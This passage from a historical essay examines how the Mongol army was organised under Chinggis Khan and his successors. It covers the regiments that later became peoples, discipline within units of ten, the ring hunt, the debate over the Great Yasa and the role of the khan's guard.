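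He supports this argument with the titles of the chiefs. Temüjin's forebears included the Liao commander and deputy whose offices survive in their names, and rulers of the Kereyid, the Naiman and the Tatars called themselves *buyuruq* khan, which Rashid al-Din explains as "commander". Temüjin himself was both a khan to his own people and a *ja'ut quri*, a minor officer of the Jin. Some scholars have also matched the names of Liao divisions with those of later peoples. They are fairly confident about the Merkit and the Uriangqai (Jelme's people) and less confident about the Onggirad and the Naiman.

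A Kitan title does not prove that a group was a Liao division, though. Toghril's son was called Senggüm, yet for most of the Liao period the Kereyid were a subordinate kingdom rather than a division. (The Liao did split them under military governors after 1003.) A steppe chief could have adopted a Kitan title because it sounded impressive, as Toghril did with the Chinese *wang*. The Liao also made some of their divisions by cutting up large groups that already existed, and the theory does not by itself explain those groups. Munkh-Erdene traces the pattern back through earlier empires and concedes that it does not account for every case.

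His explanation works best for the Mongols themselves, who had lived in or near Liao territory, and less well for the Naiman in the far west. But it answers the question Sneath left open, by tracing the noble houses back to officials. It also shows that units could become peoples without anybody planning it, as the Jürkin had on a small scale and the thousands of 1206 did across much of Asia.

### The names that came back

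Hüle'ü's Mongol state in Iran collapsed after its ruler died in 1335 without an heir. A Jalayir family and a Suldus family were among those that fought over its territory, and the Jalayir family ruled from Baghdad until the fifteenth century. In the Central Asian lands of Chinggis Khan's son Cha'adai, Barlas, Arlat, Suldus and Jalayir chiefs competed for power until Timur (Tamerlane), a Barlas, defeated his rivals in 1370. A Qongirat (Turkic for Onggirad) family ruled Khwarazm, south of the Aral Sea, until Timur destroyed their state as well.

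The families that came to power as the empire weakened had risen under the Mongols. The conventional reading is that they were tribes Chinggis Khan had suppressed, now coming back. Their names were older than 1206, but most of the groups had been weak then. The Jalayir had been hereditary servants of the Jürkin, the Suldus of Sorqan Shira had served the Tayichi'ud, the Arlat were Bo'orchu's people, and the Barlas were a junior branch of the Mongol nobility. All four had commanders on the list of 1206. If suppressed tribes had been re-emerging, one would expect the Kereyid and the Naiman to be prominent, but no descendant of their rulers, Toghril and Tayang Khan, founded a state in the fourteenth century.

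*Political Order in Pre-Modern Eurasia* treats the Barlas, Arlat, Suldus and Jalayir of Central Asia as former thousands. The Barlas are the clearest case. According to the *Secret History* (§243), when Chinggis Khan divided his people among his family, he gave Cha'adai a commander called Qarachar, who was a Barlas. Timur's historians claimed Qarachar as Timur's ancestor and had every reason to exaggerate his importance, but the *Secret History*'s mention of him is fairly reliable because the book was finished more than a century before Timur took power.

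The army's rules explain how a regiment could become a people. According to the *Yuan shi*, a descendant of a commander who died in battle inherited his rank, while the heir of one who died of illness started one grade lower. Later the court dropped this distinction, and only a crime could cost a family its command. Members of a regiment could not leave it. After one family had led the same households for a century, married their daughters and decided where they camped, outsiders would call all of them by the commander's name. A Jalayir thousand in Iran might have had few Jalayir in it at first.

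The Qongirat (Onggirad) are a harder case, because they were among the peoples Chinggis Khan had kept whole. Their chiefs in the east went on marrying into the Yuan imperial family and held lands there, while the Qongirat of Khwarazm belonged to a branch that had ended up under Jochi's descendants in the west. At most, part of the old people had survived and become a new power in a region where its ancestors had never lived.

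Other groups had no old name to revive. The Qara'unas, who grew out of garrisons, were as powerful in Central Asia as the Barlas. The Yasa'uri took their name from a fourteenth-century prince. Both behaved much like the four groups with older-sounding names, which suggests that none of them needed ancient kinship to hold together. Some of the organisation also dated from after 1206, since Kebek, a descendant of Cha'adai, rearranged the *tümens* of Central Asia between 1318 and 1326.

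The conventional view has one good piece of evidence, which is that the names of the Kereyid and the Naiman survived among ordinary herders. There are still Kerei and Naiman among the Kazakhs today. If Chinggis Khan had mixed these peoples as thoroughly as he wished, the names should have faded once nobody ruled under them. Many herders must have kept telling their children which people they belonged to, whatever was recorded in the register of their thousand. Munkh-Erdene can call such names labels left over from broken states, but people do not usually keep a label for eight hundred years unless it means something to them, perhaps whom they may marry or ask for help.

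Whether a Mongol group is called a "tribe" depends greatly on the historian. Books about the sixteenth century usually describe the Jalaid, the Naiman and the Keshigten as tribes. After the Manchu conquest, each formed a Qing banner under its existing noble family, and historians then describe them as banners or principalities. "Keshigten" means the people of the *keshig*, Chinggis Khan's guard, so this tribe cannot be older than the army that supposedly abolished tribes.

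## What kept a unit of ten together, and was there a written law behind it?

For most of the year a ten was a cluster of households that camped near one another. Carpini writes that the emperor chose where each chief should live, that the chief placed his commanders of a thousand, and so on down to the commanders of ten. Nobody dared live anywhere else. When the army marched, men from these households rode out together, so a commander of ten mostly led his neighbours, and probably some of his relatives. None of these men left an account of life in a ten, so we rely on foreign visitors and on Juvaini, who had been to Mongolia but wrote as an official rather than a soldier.

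### Tents, needles and plunder

The men travelled light. The Venetian traveller Marco Polo, who lived under Qubilai, lists two leather flasks for milk, a small pot for cooking meat and a small tent to keep off the rain. He describes this as one man's kit, but the men in a unit of ten probably shared, since they hardly needed ten pots. Carpini noticed that Mongols shared their food readily, although they had little of it, and that they still sang and played after a day or two without eating.

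He also tells a story about the origin of one of their food laws. Chinggis Khan's army was starving on the way home from a distant country when the men found the fresh entrails of an animal. They threw out the dung, cooked the rest and ate it with Chinggis Khan, who ordered that nobody should throw away any edible part of an animal. The people of that distant country supposedly lived underground because they could not bear the noise of the sunrise, so the famine may be a legend too.

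According to Juvaini, the Mongols specified everything the army needed before a campaign, from weapons to banners, needles, ropes, donkeys and camels. Every man provided his share "according to his ten or hundred", which suggests that a ten owed some items jointly, since it would be odd to ask each rider for a camel. At the review, officers punished men severely if even a small item was missing. Carpini says each man needed at least two or three bows (or one good one), three large quivers full of arrows, an axe, and ropes for hauling siege engines.

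Juvaini claims that there was true equality in the army, because each man worked as hard as the next and nobody paid attention to wealth or power. Carpini noticed differences between rich and poor. Rich men had swords, and armour for themselves and their horses. At a river, the nobles packed their clothes into a round leather boat, sat on top and had a horse tow them across, while a poor man hung his belongings from his horse's tail in a leather bag. Juvaini had a reason to exaggerate, because the same passage attacks other kings, whose officers claimed pay for men they did not have and passed off one soldier as another at inspections. He illustrates this with a joke about a shepherd whose sheep existed only in the register.

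A squad also falls apart if its members stop to loot. In 1202 Temüjin ordered that nobody take booty until the battle was won, and this seems to have remained the rule. Carpini reports that the advance guard took no plunder and that the army behind it collected everything. De Re Militari, a website on medieval warfare, reprints a shorter English version of his account, in which the Mongols kill "without pity or mercy" anyone who runs for the spoil before the victory. Altan and Quchar had only lost their loot when they broke the order in 1202. Perhaps the penalty had become harsher, or Temüjin had been lenient with relatives, or Carpini's informants wanted to impress him.

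Zhao Gong writes that the Mongols divided the plunder from a city in fixed shares, from the highest rank to the lowest. They set aside one share for Chinggis Khan, and ministers who had stayed on the steppe also received something. In the 1230s Peng Daya and Xu Ting described a looser arrangement, in which soldiers entered a fallen city in order of merit and the first man at a house planted an arrow by the door to keep the others out. Either way, a man who had spent the battle minding spare horses could expect a share, and the riders in front had less reason to dismount and loot.

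### The ring hunt

The Mongols' largest training exercise was a hunt. According to Juvaini, Chinggis Khan thought hunting a proper occupation for army commanders. It would teach their men to approach and surround a quarry, and get them used to the bow and to hardship.

At the beginning of winter the khan told the troops around his camp to get ready for a hunt, and each ten sent several men. Scouts went ahead to find out what game there was. The hunters then formed a right wing, a left wing and a centre, as in war, and spread out into a ring. For one to three months they drove the animals slowly inwards, day and night, and sent messengers to tell the khan how much game they had and where it had come from. Officers severely punished any man who moved ahead of the line or fell behind it. If an animal broke through, they held an inquiry and clubbed the commanders of the thousand, the hundred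 and the ten responsible, and often killed them.

When the ring was small enough, the hunters closed it with ropes hung with felt. The khan rode in first and shot until he was tired of it. Then he watched from a hill while the princes took their turn, followed by the commanders and finally the ordinary soldiers. After several days, when only a few wounded and starving animals remained, some old men asked the khan to let the animals go. Juvaini says Mongol warfare was just like this, because it left only a few broken-down wretches near a battlefield.

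Some of Juvaini's figures cannot be right. He has the men standing shoulder to shoulder around a ring two or three parasangs across. A parasang was about six kilometres, so the ring would have been at least 38 kilometres round and, at one man to a metre, would have needed some 38,000 men. That is more than a third of the army of 1206, yet he says only several men from each ten among the nearby troops took part. Either the final ring was much smaller or the ropes filled wide gaps between the hunters.

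The hunting drive must still have been excellent practice. It tested a squad for weeks, in the cold and with tired horses, rather than for the few hours of a battle. The men had to keep level with neighbours they often could not see, post watches at night and pass messages along the line. Mistakes were easy to trace, because everyone knew whose part of the ring the deer had got through. A commander could find out which of his tens were reliable before they faced an enemy.

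On campaign, however, Chinggis Khan limited hunting. In §199 of the *Secret History* he warns Sübe'etei, who is setting out after the Merkit, that there will be a lot of game on the way and that the men must not chase it, though they may hunt within limits to stretch their provisions. To keep them from galloping and wearing out the horses, he tells Sübe'etei to have them take the cruppers off their saddles and ride with the bridle loose. Sübe'etei is to beat anyone who disobeys.

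### Ten men answer for one

Historians usually describe Mongol discipline from a single paragraph by Carpini, which Dawson (1966), in *Mission to Asia*, prints in full. It has four rules about battle:

- If one, two, three or more men of a ten run away, the whole ten dies.
- If a whole ten runs away, the rest of the hundred dies, "if they do not flee too".
- If some of a ten go boldly forward and the others do not follow, the others die.
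- If the enemy captures some of a ten and the others do not rescue them, the others die.

Carpini then sums up by saying that the Mongols execute everyone who flees, unless they all retreat together. This does not quite match the first two rules, under which men who stayed where they were are also executed. The shorter version on De Re Militari has the summary and the last two rules but leaves out the first two, so its readers would think that only the man who fled was punished for fleeing.

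Simon of Saint-Quentin's *History of the Tartars* gives another account from the same years. Simon was a Dominican friar on a papal embassy to the Mongol army in the Middle East in 1247. In this passage, Chinggis Khan proposes to put one man in charge of every four, with commanders of ten, twenty and so on above him. The penalty for disobedience is death, and it falls on the person who disobeys. No other writer mentions units of five or twenty, so Simon may have misunderstood his informants.

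The Chinese envoys also describe penalties for individuals. Zhao Gong reports that the Mongols executed anyone who disobeyed orders in front of the enemy, even a nobleman. According to Peng Daya and Xu Ting, offenders who were not executed had to join the assault troops and went free after three or four missions. Those guilty of the lightest offences lost half their property.

The field orders in the *Secret History* are milder still. When Dörbei Doqshin led the second expedition against the Tumad, the forest people who had killed Boro'ul, he had his men cut a path through the mountains with axes and saws. He made each of them carry ten rods for beating any soldier who lost heart (§240). He evidently expected to need the beaten men afterwards.

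No chronicler seems to record a case in which the Mongols executed a whole ten because one man had fled. Such a case would most likely follow a big defeat. In 1221 Shigi Qutuqu lost a battle at Parwan, in what is now Afghanistan, and his men ran, but the accounts mention no executions afterwards. Carpini himself writes that in Hungary in 1241 the Mongols were so frightened that they all tried to run away. Batu, a son of Jochi, drew his sword and stood in their way, but he did not threaten to punish anyone. "Do not flee, for if you do, not one will escape," he told them, adding that Chinggis Khan had foretold their deaths and that if the time had come they should endure it.

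As Carpini describes it, the rule is consistent with both defeats, because an army that retreats as a whole has not broken it. The lack of recorded executions doesn't prove that the Mongols never enforced the rule, since chroniclers took little interest in ordinary soldiers and a threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out. But the main witness is one friar, so we can be fairly sure only that Mongols told foreigners about such a rule.

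### How shared punishment works, and how it fails

A commander of a thousand cannot watch every man, especially in the dust and noise of battle, but the nine men riding beside a frightened soldier can see that he is about to bolt. Without a shared penalty they have little reason to stop him, since he may be a cousin or a friend and they would lose only one archer. If they will be executed for his escape, they will talk him out of it or grab his bridle. The soldier also knows that if he flees, the other nine will die, and their families camp next to his own. Shared punishment makes the men who know each soldier best responsible for guarding him, so the army needs no extra guards.

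Once one man has fled, the rule gives the others a reason to follow him. Suppose that a rider has one chance in ten of dying if he holds his place, and an even chance of being caught by his officers if he runs. He would do better to stay. But if the man beside him has already fled and the officers apply the rule strictly, the rider will be put to death even if he survives the battle. Staying then means almost certain death, while running still gives him an even chance. All nine remaining men are in the same position, and if they flee, so are the other ninety men of the hundred. Carpini's clause "if they do not flee too" makes this worse, because it means that those who run are safe as long as everybody does.

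Shared punishment therefore works well against a single coward but badly against a general panic. In a famous story from China, Sima Qian tells how heavy rain held up nine hundred conscripts on the way to their post in 209 BC, the year Modu became ruler of the Xiongnu. The penalty for arriving late was death, so two of their leaders, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, argued that they might as well rebel. The revolts that followed brought down the Qin dynasty.

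An army can reduce the danger by giving the other nine a reason to stay, such as a chance to save themselves by catching the runaway or by fighting well for the rest of the day. Carpini doesn't mention such a chance, but the assault missions that Peng Daya and Xu Ting describe did give a condemned man some hope.

The other two rules also had drawbacks. If a ten had to follow anyone who charged, one reckless rider could commit nine others to an attack that no officer had ordered. If it had to rescue prisoners, an enemy who captured one Mongol could draw his comrades into an ambush. The Mongols presumably accepted these risks because they wanted men who trusted one another to come to their aid.

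### No way to leave

The system depended on a rule that any man who changed units was put to death. Juvaini writes that the Mongols also punished whoever took him in, so even a prince would not accept the lowliest person into his company. In Juvaini's view, this kept soldiers from taking liberties with their commanders, because they had nowhere else to go, and kept other commanders from luring them away.

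Carpini visited the Mongols several years before Juvaini wrote his book, so his remark that nobody dared to live outside his assigned place independently supports Juvaini's account. The ban on leaving seems to have been real, at least by the 1240s.

An unhappy herder could no longer move to a better lord, as the Je'üriyet had, and could only complain to someone above his commander. He may have had some hope there, since Juvaini also claims that the khan could send a single horseman to behead the commander of a hundred thousand men on the other side of the empire. But complaining to a distant khan was far harder than moving away.

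The ban stopped individuals from leaving, but it also bound them to follow their commander if he left. In 1296 an Oirat commander in Iraq, afraid of the new Mongol ruler of Iran, fled to Mamluk Syria with ten thousand or more of his people, who went together with their families.

### A book of laws?

Juvaini calls the ban on changing units a *yasa* (in Mongolian *jasaq*), which means a command or law of the khan. He writes that Chinggis Khan had his yasas written down on rolls, known as the Great Book of Yasas. The leading princes kept these in their treasury. They took them out when a new khan came to the throne, when a great army assembled, or when they met to discuss affairs of state, and followed the instructions in them, including those on how to destroy cities.

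From this passage and some later ones, historians concluded that Chinggis Khan had issued a code of laws, the Great Yasa. The French orientalist François Pétis de la Croix, whose biography of Chinggis came out in 1710, linked the code to the quriltai of 1206, as many writers have since. Others tried to piece the lost text together from quotations. A Mongolian scholar, Nyam-Osor, has reconstructed a code with two parts, about fifteen chapters and 118 regulations.

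Much of the material for these reconstructions came from Maqrizi, an Egyptian historian who died in 1442. His list prescribes death for adultery, sodomy, deliberate lying, sorcery, taking sides in other people's quarrels, and urinating into water or ashes, as well as for any merchant who goes bankrupt three times on borrowed goods. A modern reference series prints the list as *Great Yasa of Chinggis Khan*, with Chinggis Khan as its author. Milestone Documents' *Genghis Khan*, an analysis that accompanies the text, notes Maqrizi's claim that the Yasa was engraved on steel tablets. It also explains that Egyptians cared about Mongol law because the Mamluk sultanate was at war with the Mongols of Iran for decades, was allied with those of the Golden Horde north of the Black Sea, and took in deserters from Iran.

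Maqrizi said he had heard about the Yasa from a man called Ibn al-Burhan, who had seen a copy in Baghdad. In a series of articles in the early 1970s, David Ayalon, a historian of the Mamluks, showed that Maqrizi had copied an earlier encyclopedist, al-Umari, without saying so, and that al-Umari had ultimately taken his account from Juvaini. In his Encyclopaedia Iranica article *Yāsā* (2013), the historian Peter Jackson writes that this leaves Juvaini as virtually the only source for what was in the Yasa. Al-Umari added some provisions that are not in the surviving text of Juvaini's book, but nobody knows where he found them.

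Maqrizi also wanted to accuse the sultan's chamberlains of judging ordinary Muslims by Mongol law instead of Islamic law, so a detailed, foreign and harsh Yasa suited his argument. Ayalon showed that this charge was groundless too, because the chamberlains applied the sultan's own justice. He discredited most of the evidence for what the code contained, but he still believed that it had existed.

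### Doubts and replies

David Morgan, a British historian of the Mongols, went further in 1986. He pointed out that §203 of the *Secret History*, the passage usually cited as evidence for a law code of 1206, mentions only the register that Shigi Qutuqu was to keep, not laws. A record of judgments is useful to later judges, but it is not a code. Rashid al-Din does say that Chinggis Khan set in order the *yasaq* and the *yusun* ("custom") of kingship, but this is rather vague, and there are few other references of this kind.

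De Rachewiltz replied in the 1990s that a written Yasa had existed. According to Juvaini, when Ögedei took the throne in 1229 the princes produced Chinggis Khan's yasas, confirmed them and declared that nobody might change them. That would have been difficult unless people agreed on what the collection contained. In 1246 Ögedei's son Güyük, the new khan, sent the pope a letter ordering him to come to the Mongol court in person and hear every command of the yasa. The original letter survives and is evidence independent of Juvaini.

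The letter shows that the khan could speak of the yasa as one thing containing many commands, but not that anyone had put those commands in order or kept them in one book. The princes' oath is also less final than it sounds, because at his accession Güyük declared Ögedei's yasas inviolable too. By then the yasa had grown to include the orders of two khans.

In 2005 Morgan softened his position and allowed that there may have been a written Yasa. By then the two sides agreed on much. Ayalon, who believed in the code, had shown that nobody could reconstruct it. Those who doubted it had no reason to deny that Chinggis Khan issued binding orders or that clerks wrote some of them down, since the Mongol chancery was producing documents in Uighur script well before he died. Jackson, who takes a middle view, thinks that many yasas began as rulings for a particular occasion and became permanent by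 1229 at the latest. From then on, in his view, people treated them as a recognisable body of rules, though not necessarily a systematic or complete one.

Carpini, who was at Güyük's court, gives more support to this view than to the existence of a code. He attributes particular statutes to Chinggis Khan, such as one that forbade any prince to take the throne without election by the others and one that forbade peace with any people that had not submitted. But he also says that the Mongols had no law about doing right or avoiding sin, only a number of traditional offences, such as putting a knife into a fire. *The Law of the Mongols as Seen by John of Plano Carpini* compares his passages on bans, crimes and statutes with other travellers' accounts and later ethnography.

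### Law or custom?

Denise Aigle, a French historian, argued in 2004 that Muslim writers had confused the Yasa with *yosun*, which the Mongols kept separate. The Yasa dealt with government, the army and the post-horse system. *Yosun* was custom, including the taboos on washing in running water and on killing an animal by cutting its throat. This would explain why Maqrizi's list includes both bankruptcy and urinating on ashes, and why Muslims thought the Yasa was directed against their religion.

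Jackson doubts that the best writers were so confused. Juvaini had been to Mongolia, and Rashid al-Din got much of his information from Bolad, a Mongol grandee who would have known the difference. The Mongols may have caused the confusion themselves by enforcing their customs as law. But Jackson agrees with Aigle that they enforced the taboos only now and then, when someone broke them in public or seemed to put the khan in danger by angering the spirits. Juvaini claims that Cha'adai, the strictest of Chinggis Khan's sons, frightened people so much that nobody dared to slaughter sheep in the Muslim way in Khorasan, in north-eastern Iran. Yet his stories of people in trouble for it all take place near Ögedei's court in Mongolia. When Qubilai banned the practice in China in 1280, he complained in his edict that enforcement had been lax since Güyük's time, and he gave up the ban after seven years.

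People could appeal to the Yasa without agreeing on its text. In 1334 Mongol nobles in Central Asia overthrew their khan, Tarmashirin, for breaking it. One historian says that Tarmashirin, a Muslim convert, had rejected the Yasa in favour of Islamic law. The traveller Ibn Battuta says instead that he had failed to visit the eastern part of his lands and hold the yearly assembly there.

Whether the code existed mattered little to the men in a ten. Hardly any of them could read, and if Juvaini is right, the rolls were kept in the princes' treasury. A commander of ten needed a few rules he could remember, regular occasions to practise them, and officers who would back him up. The hunt, the review and the public execution of runaways provided these. Rules could be specific to a campaign, like the one about loose bridles.

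Punishment could also depend on who had disobeyed. In the same orders of §199, Chinggis Khan tells Sübe'etei to send back any offender the khan knows, so that the khan can deal with him. Sübe'etei can execute any others on the spot.

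## What was the khan's guard for?

Most of the soldiers whom Chinggis Khan knew personally must have served in his guard, the *keshig*. Poghosyan's *Keshig in Caucasus* cites two rival explanations of the word, which derive it either from a Turkic term for a turn of duty or from a Mongolian term for someone close and dear to the ruler. The guards protected the khan and ran his household. Their service also prepared young men for command and kept the sons and brothers of his officers within his reach. The *Secret History* describes the guarding and housekeeping at length, but it mentions training only in passing and presents the service as an honour.

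### From 150 men to ten thousand

In 1204, before he marched against the Naiman, Temüjin picked eighty nightguards and seventy dayguards (§191). He took them from the sons and younger brothers of his new commanders and from ordinary free families, and he wanted them able and good-looking. He had good reason to fear a night attack, because the previous autumn he had surprised Toghril's camp in the dark, although Toghril had a bodyguard of a thousand men.

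He also told Arqai Qasar, a Jalayir, to choose a thousand brave warriors, who would fight in front of him in battle and serve as dayguards the rest of the time. With them the guard had about 1,150 men in 1204, so it grew roughly ninefold to reach ten thousand two years later. Histories that give its starting size as 150 men leave these warriors out.

At the quriltai of 1206 Chinggis Khan enlarged the guard to ten thousand men (§§224–226). A thousand were nightguards and a thousand were quiverbearers, who carried bows in his presence. The other eight thousand were dayguards, including Arqai's warriors. Jelme's son commanded the quiverbearers, and relatives of Bo'orchu, Muqali, Jürchedei and Alchi each commanded a thousand dayguards. The families that led the rest of the army therefore also helped run the guard.

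The rule for recruits in §224 set how many people each young man had to bring. If one son came from every commander of a thousand and of a hundred, and every unit had its full number of officers, the sum is:

| Father's rank | Brought by each son | Men per family | Families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a thousand | one younger brother, ten companions | 12 | 95 | 1,140 |
| Commander of a hundred | one younger brother, five companions | 7 | 950 | 6,650 |
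| Both | | | 1,045 | 7,790 |

That leaves 2,210 places. Each son of a commander of ten or an ordinary free man brought a younger brother and three companions, so 442 such families would have filled these places. Fewer than one in twenty commanders of ten needed to send a son.

This works neatly only if the companions counted as guards. In §228 Chinggis Khan also mentions the guards' attendants, who ranked below them. If the companions were these attendants, the 1,045 senior families supplied only 2,090 guards, and almost four thousand humbler families had to send a son and a brother. The text is unclear on this, and some commanders would have had no grown son to send.

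The *Yuan shi* gives another reason for caution, because it records that the guard started small and grew to 14,000. In the *Secret History* the princes hand over all ten thousand guards to Ögedei in 1229 (§269), and Marco Polo puts Qubilai's guard at 12,000. A guard of about ten thousand is therefore believable from the 1230s onwards, but the figure for 1206 may have been a target.

Each recruit's horses and companions came from his father's unit of a thousand or a hundred, up to a fixed limit, and Chinggis Khan threatened to punish any commander who held them back.

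### Who watched the tent?

At sunset the dayguards and quiverbearers handed the camp over to the nightguards and slept elsewhere. They came back in the morning, after the khan had drunk his broth (§192). The nightguards lay around the khan's tent and stood at its door. They arrested anyone who walked near it after dark, and if an intruder tried to get in, they were to split his head open. A messenger with urgent news had to report to them first and speak from behind the tent. Anyone who asked how many of them were on duty lost his horse, his saddle and the clothes he was wearing. They once arrested a trusted officer called Eljigidei for walking past them in the evening (§229).

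The guard formed the centre of the army in battle, but the nightguards went to war only when Chinggis Khan did (§233). He explained that they had enough to do guarding his life and moving his camp. The dayguards and quiverbearers also protected him in quarrels at home, and surrounded him when the brothers of the shaman Teb Tenggeri crowded him after the shaman's death (§245).

The nightguards also helped run the khan's household. They supervised the maidservants and the herders of camels and cattle, looked after the khan's tent-carts, standards, drums and dishes, and chose the sites for his camps. They gave out bows and armour, and some of them sat with Shigi Qutuqu when he judged lawsuits (§§232–234). The quiverbearers needed the nightguards' permission to serve food, and had to serve the nightguards first.

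A khan's safety depended partly on the people who prepared his food, because they could guard against poison and were close by if someone attacked. The Tatars had killed Temüjin's father with poisoned food. On another occasion, a Tatar came into the tent of Temüjin's mother, Ö'elün, as a hungry beggar, seized the five-year-old Tolui and ran outside, drawing a knife. Boro'ul's wife caught the man by his plaits and made him drop the knife. Jelme and another companion, who were slaughtering an ox behind the tent, ran up and killed him (§214). To judge by Tolui's age, this happened before the guard existed.

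### Three days on duty

The guards served in four shifts of three days and three nights (§227), so each man was on duty for three days in every twelve. If the shifts were equal, about 2,500 men were on duty at any time. The others probably camped at some distance, if only to find enough grass for their ponies. At Smith's figure of five ponies to a soldier, the whole guard would have needed 50,000.

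Later emperors in China kept the same timetable, at least officially. Hung (2003), in *Reexamination of Chinese Sources on the Kesig or Imperial Guard*, summarises the rota in the *Yuan shi*, which follows the twelve-day cycle of the Chinese calendar. One shift took the days of the monkey, rooster and dog, the next those of the pig, rat and ox, and so on. Hung asks whether the guards really kept to it. Marco Polo gives some evidence that they did, because he also describes four captains whose men each spent three days and nights in the palace.

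According to the *Yuan shi*, command of the four shifts was hereditary in the families of Bo'orchu, Muqali, Boro'ul and Chila'un, a son of Sorqan Shira. This cannot be quite how it began, because the *Secret History* names the first shift commanders, and only one of them, Muqali's brother Buqa, came from these families.

A dayguard who missed his turn received three strokes of the rod the first time and seven the second. If he missed a third turn without being ill or asking for leave, he received thirty-seven strokes and the khan sent him away to a distant place. The shift commander had to announce these penalties to his men at each change of duty, and if he forgot, he was the one to be blamed.

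This was mild compared with the penalties the Mongols described to Carpini. The guards were also protected from their own officers. A shift commander could not beat a guard on his own authority, because the guards were his equals. He had to report the offence to the khan, who would decide on a beating or an execution. Chinggis Khan's orders to Sübe'etei about offenders the khan knew followed the same principle. An officer who hit a guard with a rod was to be hit with a rod, and one who used his fists was to be punched.

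In §228 he went further, ranking an ordinary guard above an outside commander of a thousand, and a guard's attendant above an outside commander of a hundred. If a commander of a thousand quarrelled with a guard as though they were equals, the khan would punish the commander. Taken literally, the rule meant that a commander's son who joined the guard outranked his father. It gave the son no right to command his father's regiment, so it was probably meant to keep powerful men from bullying the khan's servants. It also showed every officer that his standing depended less on how many men he led than on how close he was to the khan.

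### Honoured sons or hostages?

Chinggis Khan speaks of his guards with affection. He praises the old nightguards who lay around his tent in snow and rain and never let him come to harm (§230), and he tells his descendants to treat the guard as a legacy from him and give them no cause for complaint (§231). He never suggests that he is keeping the young men to make sure their fathers behave.

The argument that the guards were hostages rests partly on the word for a dayguard, *turqaq* (plural *turqa'ut*). It was originally a Turkic word for a watchman, and Toghril's bodyguards had the same name. Chinese writers under the Yuan dynasty used it to mean hostages. The *Yuan shi* describes a "hostage army" of officers' sons and brothers, also called the "*turqaq* army", and the official history of the Korean kingdom of Goryeo defines *turqaq* as a hostage son. These sources were written after 1206.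 They show that people came to associate the service with hostages, which is a good reason to suspect that Chinggis Khan intended this from the start, but not proof.

The *Secret History* has one case that looks like hostage-taking. When the Jin emperor submitted to Chinggis Khan, he sent his son with a hundred companions to serve as a *turqaq* (§253). Commanders' sons also brought companions under §224, but ten each. The story of the Jin prince is doubtful. The Jin court gave Chinggis Khan a princess when it made peace in 1214, but the Chinese histories do not seem to mention a prince, and the emperor soon fled south and went on fighting.

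The evidence is much better for the next two generations. In 1241 the king of Goryeo sent the Mongols a distant relative as *turqaq*, along with ten young men of good family. The king passed the relative off as his son, and the Mongols did not find out for more than ten years. Evidently both sides understood that a hostage's value depended on how much his father cared about him.

Li Tan, a Chinese general, ruled much of Shandong for the Mongols, while his son lived at Qubilai's court in what the *Yuan shi* calls the hostages' camp. Li Tan secretly set up a relay of post-horses from the camp to his base, and rebelled in 1262 only after his son had escaped along it. Holding the son had clearly restrained him, but the guards had not watched the camp carefully enough. The next year Qubilai, citing Chinggis Khan's system as precedent, ordered the commanders in north China to send sons or brothers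 to court as *turqaq*. Poghosyan notes that Qubilai's reforms of 1263 brought many Chinese into the guard, mainly from military families.

The clearest link between hostages and the guard comes from the Caucasus. After a revolt by Georgian and Armenian nobles in 1259–61, Hüle'ü's Mongols took princes and lesser nobles as hostages. The Armenian historian Mkhit'ar Ayrivanets'i, whom Poghosyan quotes, says the Mongols called these men *k'esikdank'*, the Mongolian word for members of the *keshig* with an Armenian ending.

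In the same region, a place in the guard could be an honour as well as a way of holding hostages. Hüle'ü had already chosen handsome young sons of Armenian and Georgian princes to guard his door with sword and bow, because he admired how their people fought. A Georgian chronicler says that some carried swords or quivers, while others kept the door, looked after the khan's clothes and shoes, or held a parasol reserved for the khan's family. The chronicler thought it humiliating for Georgian nobles to do a servant's work, but the Mongols regarded it as a privilege and gave their own commanders' sons the same jobs.

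The Mongol sons recruited in 1206 were at most partly hostages. Chinggis Khan armed them and slept with them around his tent, which few people would do with prisoners. He also punished persistent shirkers by sending them away, whereas he would have kept hostages close. But service was compulsory, and a recruit who hid or refused was replaced and banished. Each family also sent a younger brother along with the son, so a commander thinking of leaving with his thousand had to consider that two of his relatives were in the khan's camp.

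### What did a young man learn there?

Chinggis Khan ordered that nobody discourage men who wished to come and learn at his side (§224). The *Secret History* does not describe any lessons. The guards would have learned by watching, since they were there when the khan received envoys, judged disputes and planned campaigns. He could also watch them for years before he gave any of them an army.

Chormaqan is the best example. He was a quiverbearer in 1221, when three of Chinggis Khan's sons shared out the captured city of Urgench and enraged their father by keeping nothing for him. Chormaqan and two other quiverbearers told the khan that the princes were like young falcons still in training, and that it would be a pity to frighten them. They offered to go and fight Baghdad instead. The khan calmed down, kept the other two with him and sent Chormaqan (§260). Other sources date his expedition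 to about 1230, under Ögedei, so the author seems to have dated it too early. But Chormaqan did conquer much of Iran and the Caucasus, and in this story his rise depends on his having been with the khan during the quarrel.

Poghosyan collects the Mongol commanders in the Caucasus whom Armenian, Georgian and Persian writers mention, and finds several quiverbearers among them, including Chormaqan's successor Baiju. The Armenian historian Kirakos Gandzakets'i calls Baiju "Bachu-ghurchi", from the Mongolian *qorchi*, "quiverbearer". Poghosyan also counts Sübe'etei as a guardsman, because Armenians knew him as "Bahatur" and the guard had a division of *ba'atut*, or braves. This evidence is weaker, because Temüjin's father was also called *ba'atur* and did not belong to anybody's guard.

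The list shows that guards became generals, but not how much their service had taught them. Recruits came largely from commanders' families, and commanders' sons inherited regiments whether or not they had served in the guard. The guard certainly gave the khan a chance to compare the recruits.

### The guard after Chinggis Khan

When Ögedei took the throne, his brothers Cha'adai and Tolui handed him their father's nightguards, quiverbearers and dayguards (§269), so the guard passed intact to the new ruler. Later, according to the *Yuan shi*, the camp of each dead emperor kept its own guard instead, as the Liao camps had done, so every reign added another. The yearly gifts of money and silk to all these men became a heavy expense for the treasury. In the early fourteenth century emperors also ordered officials to weed out Chinese and Koreans who had got into the guard under false pretences,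 which suggests that a place in it was valuable.

A place in the guard was worth having because it led to office. In a 1978 study of the Yuan army that Poghosyan cites, the historian Hsiao Ch'i-ch'ing saw the guard above all as the beginnings of an imperial administration. The *Yuan shi* lists more than fourteen kinds of post in it, including secretaries, cooks, falconers, camel-herders, musicians and thief-catchers as well as swordsmen and doorkeepers. The secretaries who drafted the khan's orders were already doing the work of government. Yao Sui, a Chinese scholar who died in 1313, reckoned that only about one official in ten came from the guard, while most had started as clerks. But the palace itself chose the posts that guardsmen received, and the Secretariat, the main office of government, only wrote out the appointments. Muqali's descendant Antong became head of a guard shift at thirteen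 and chancellor at about twenty.

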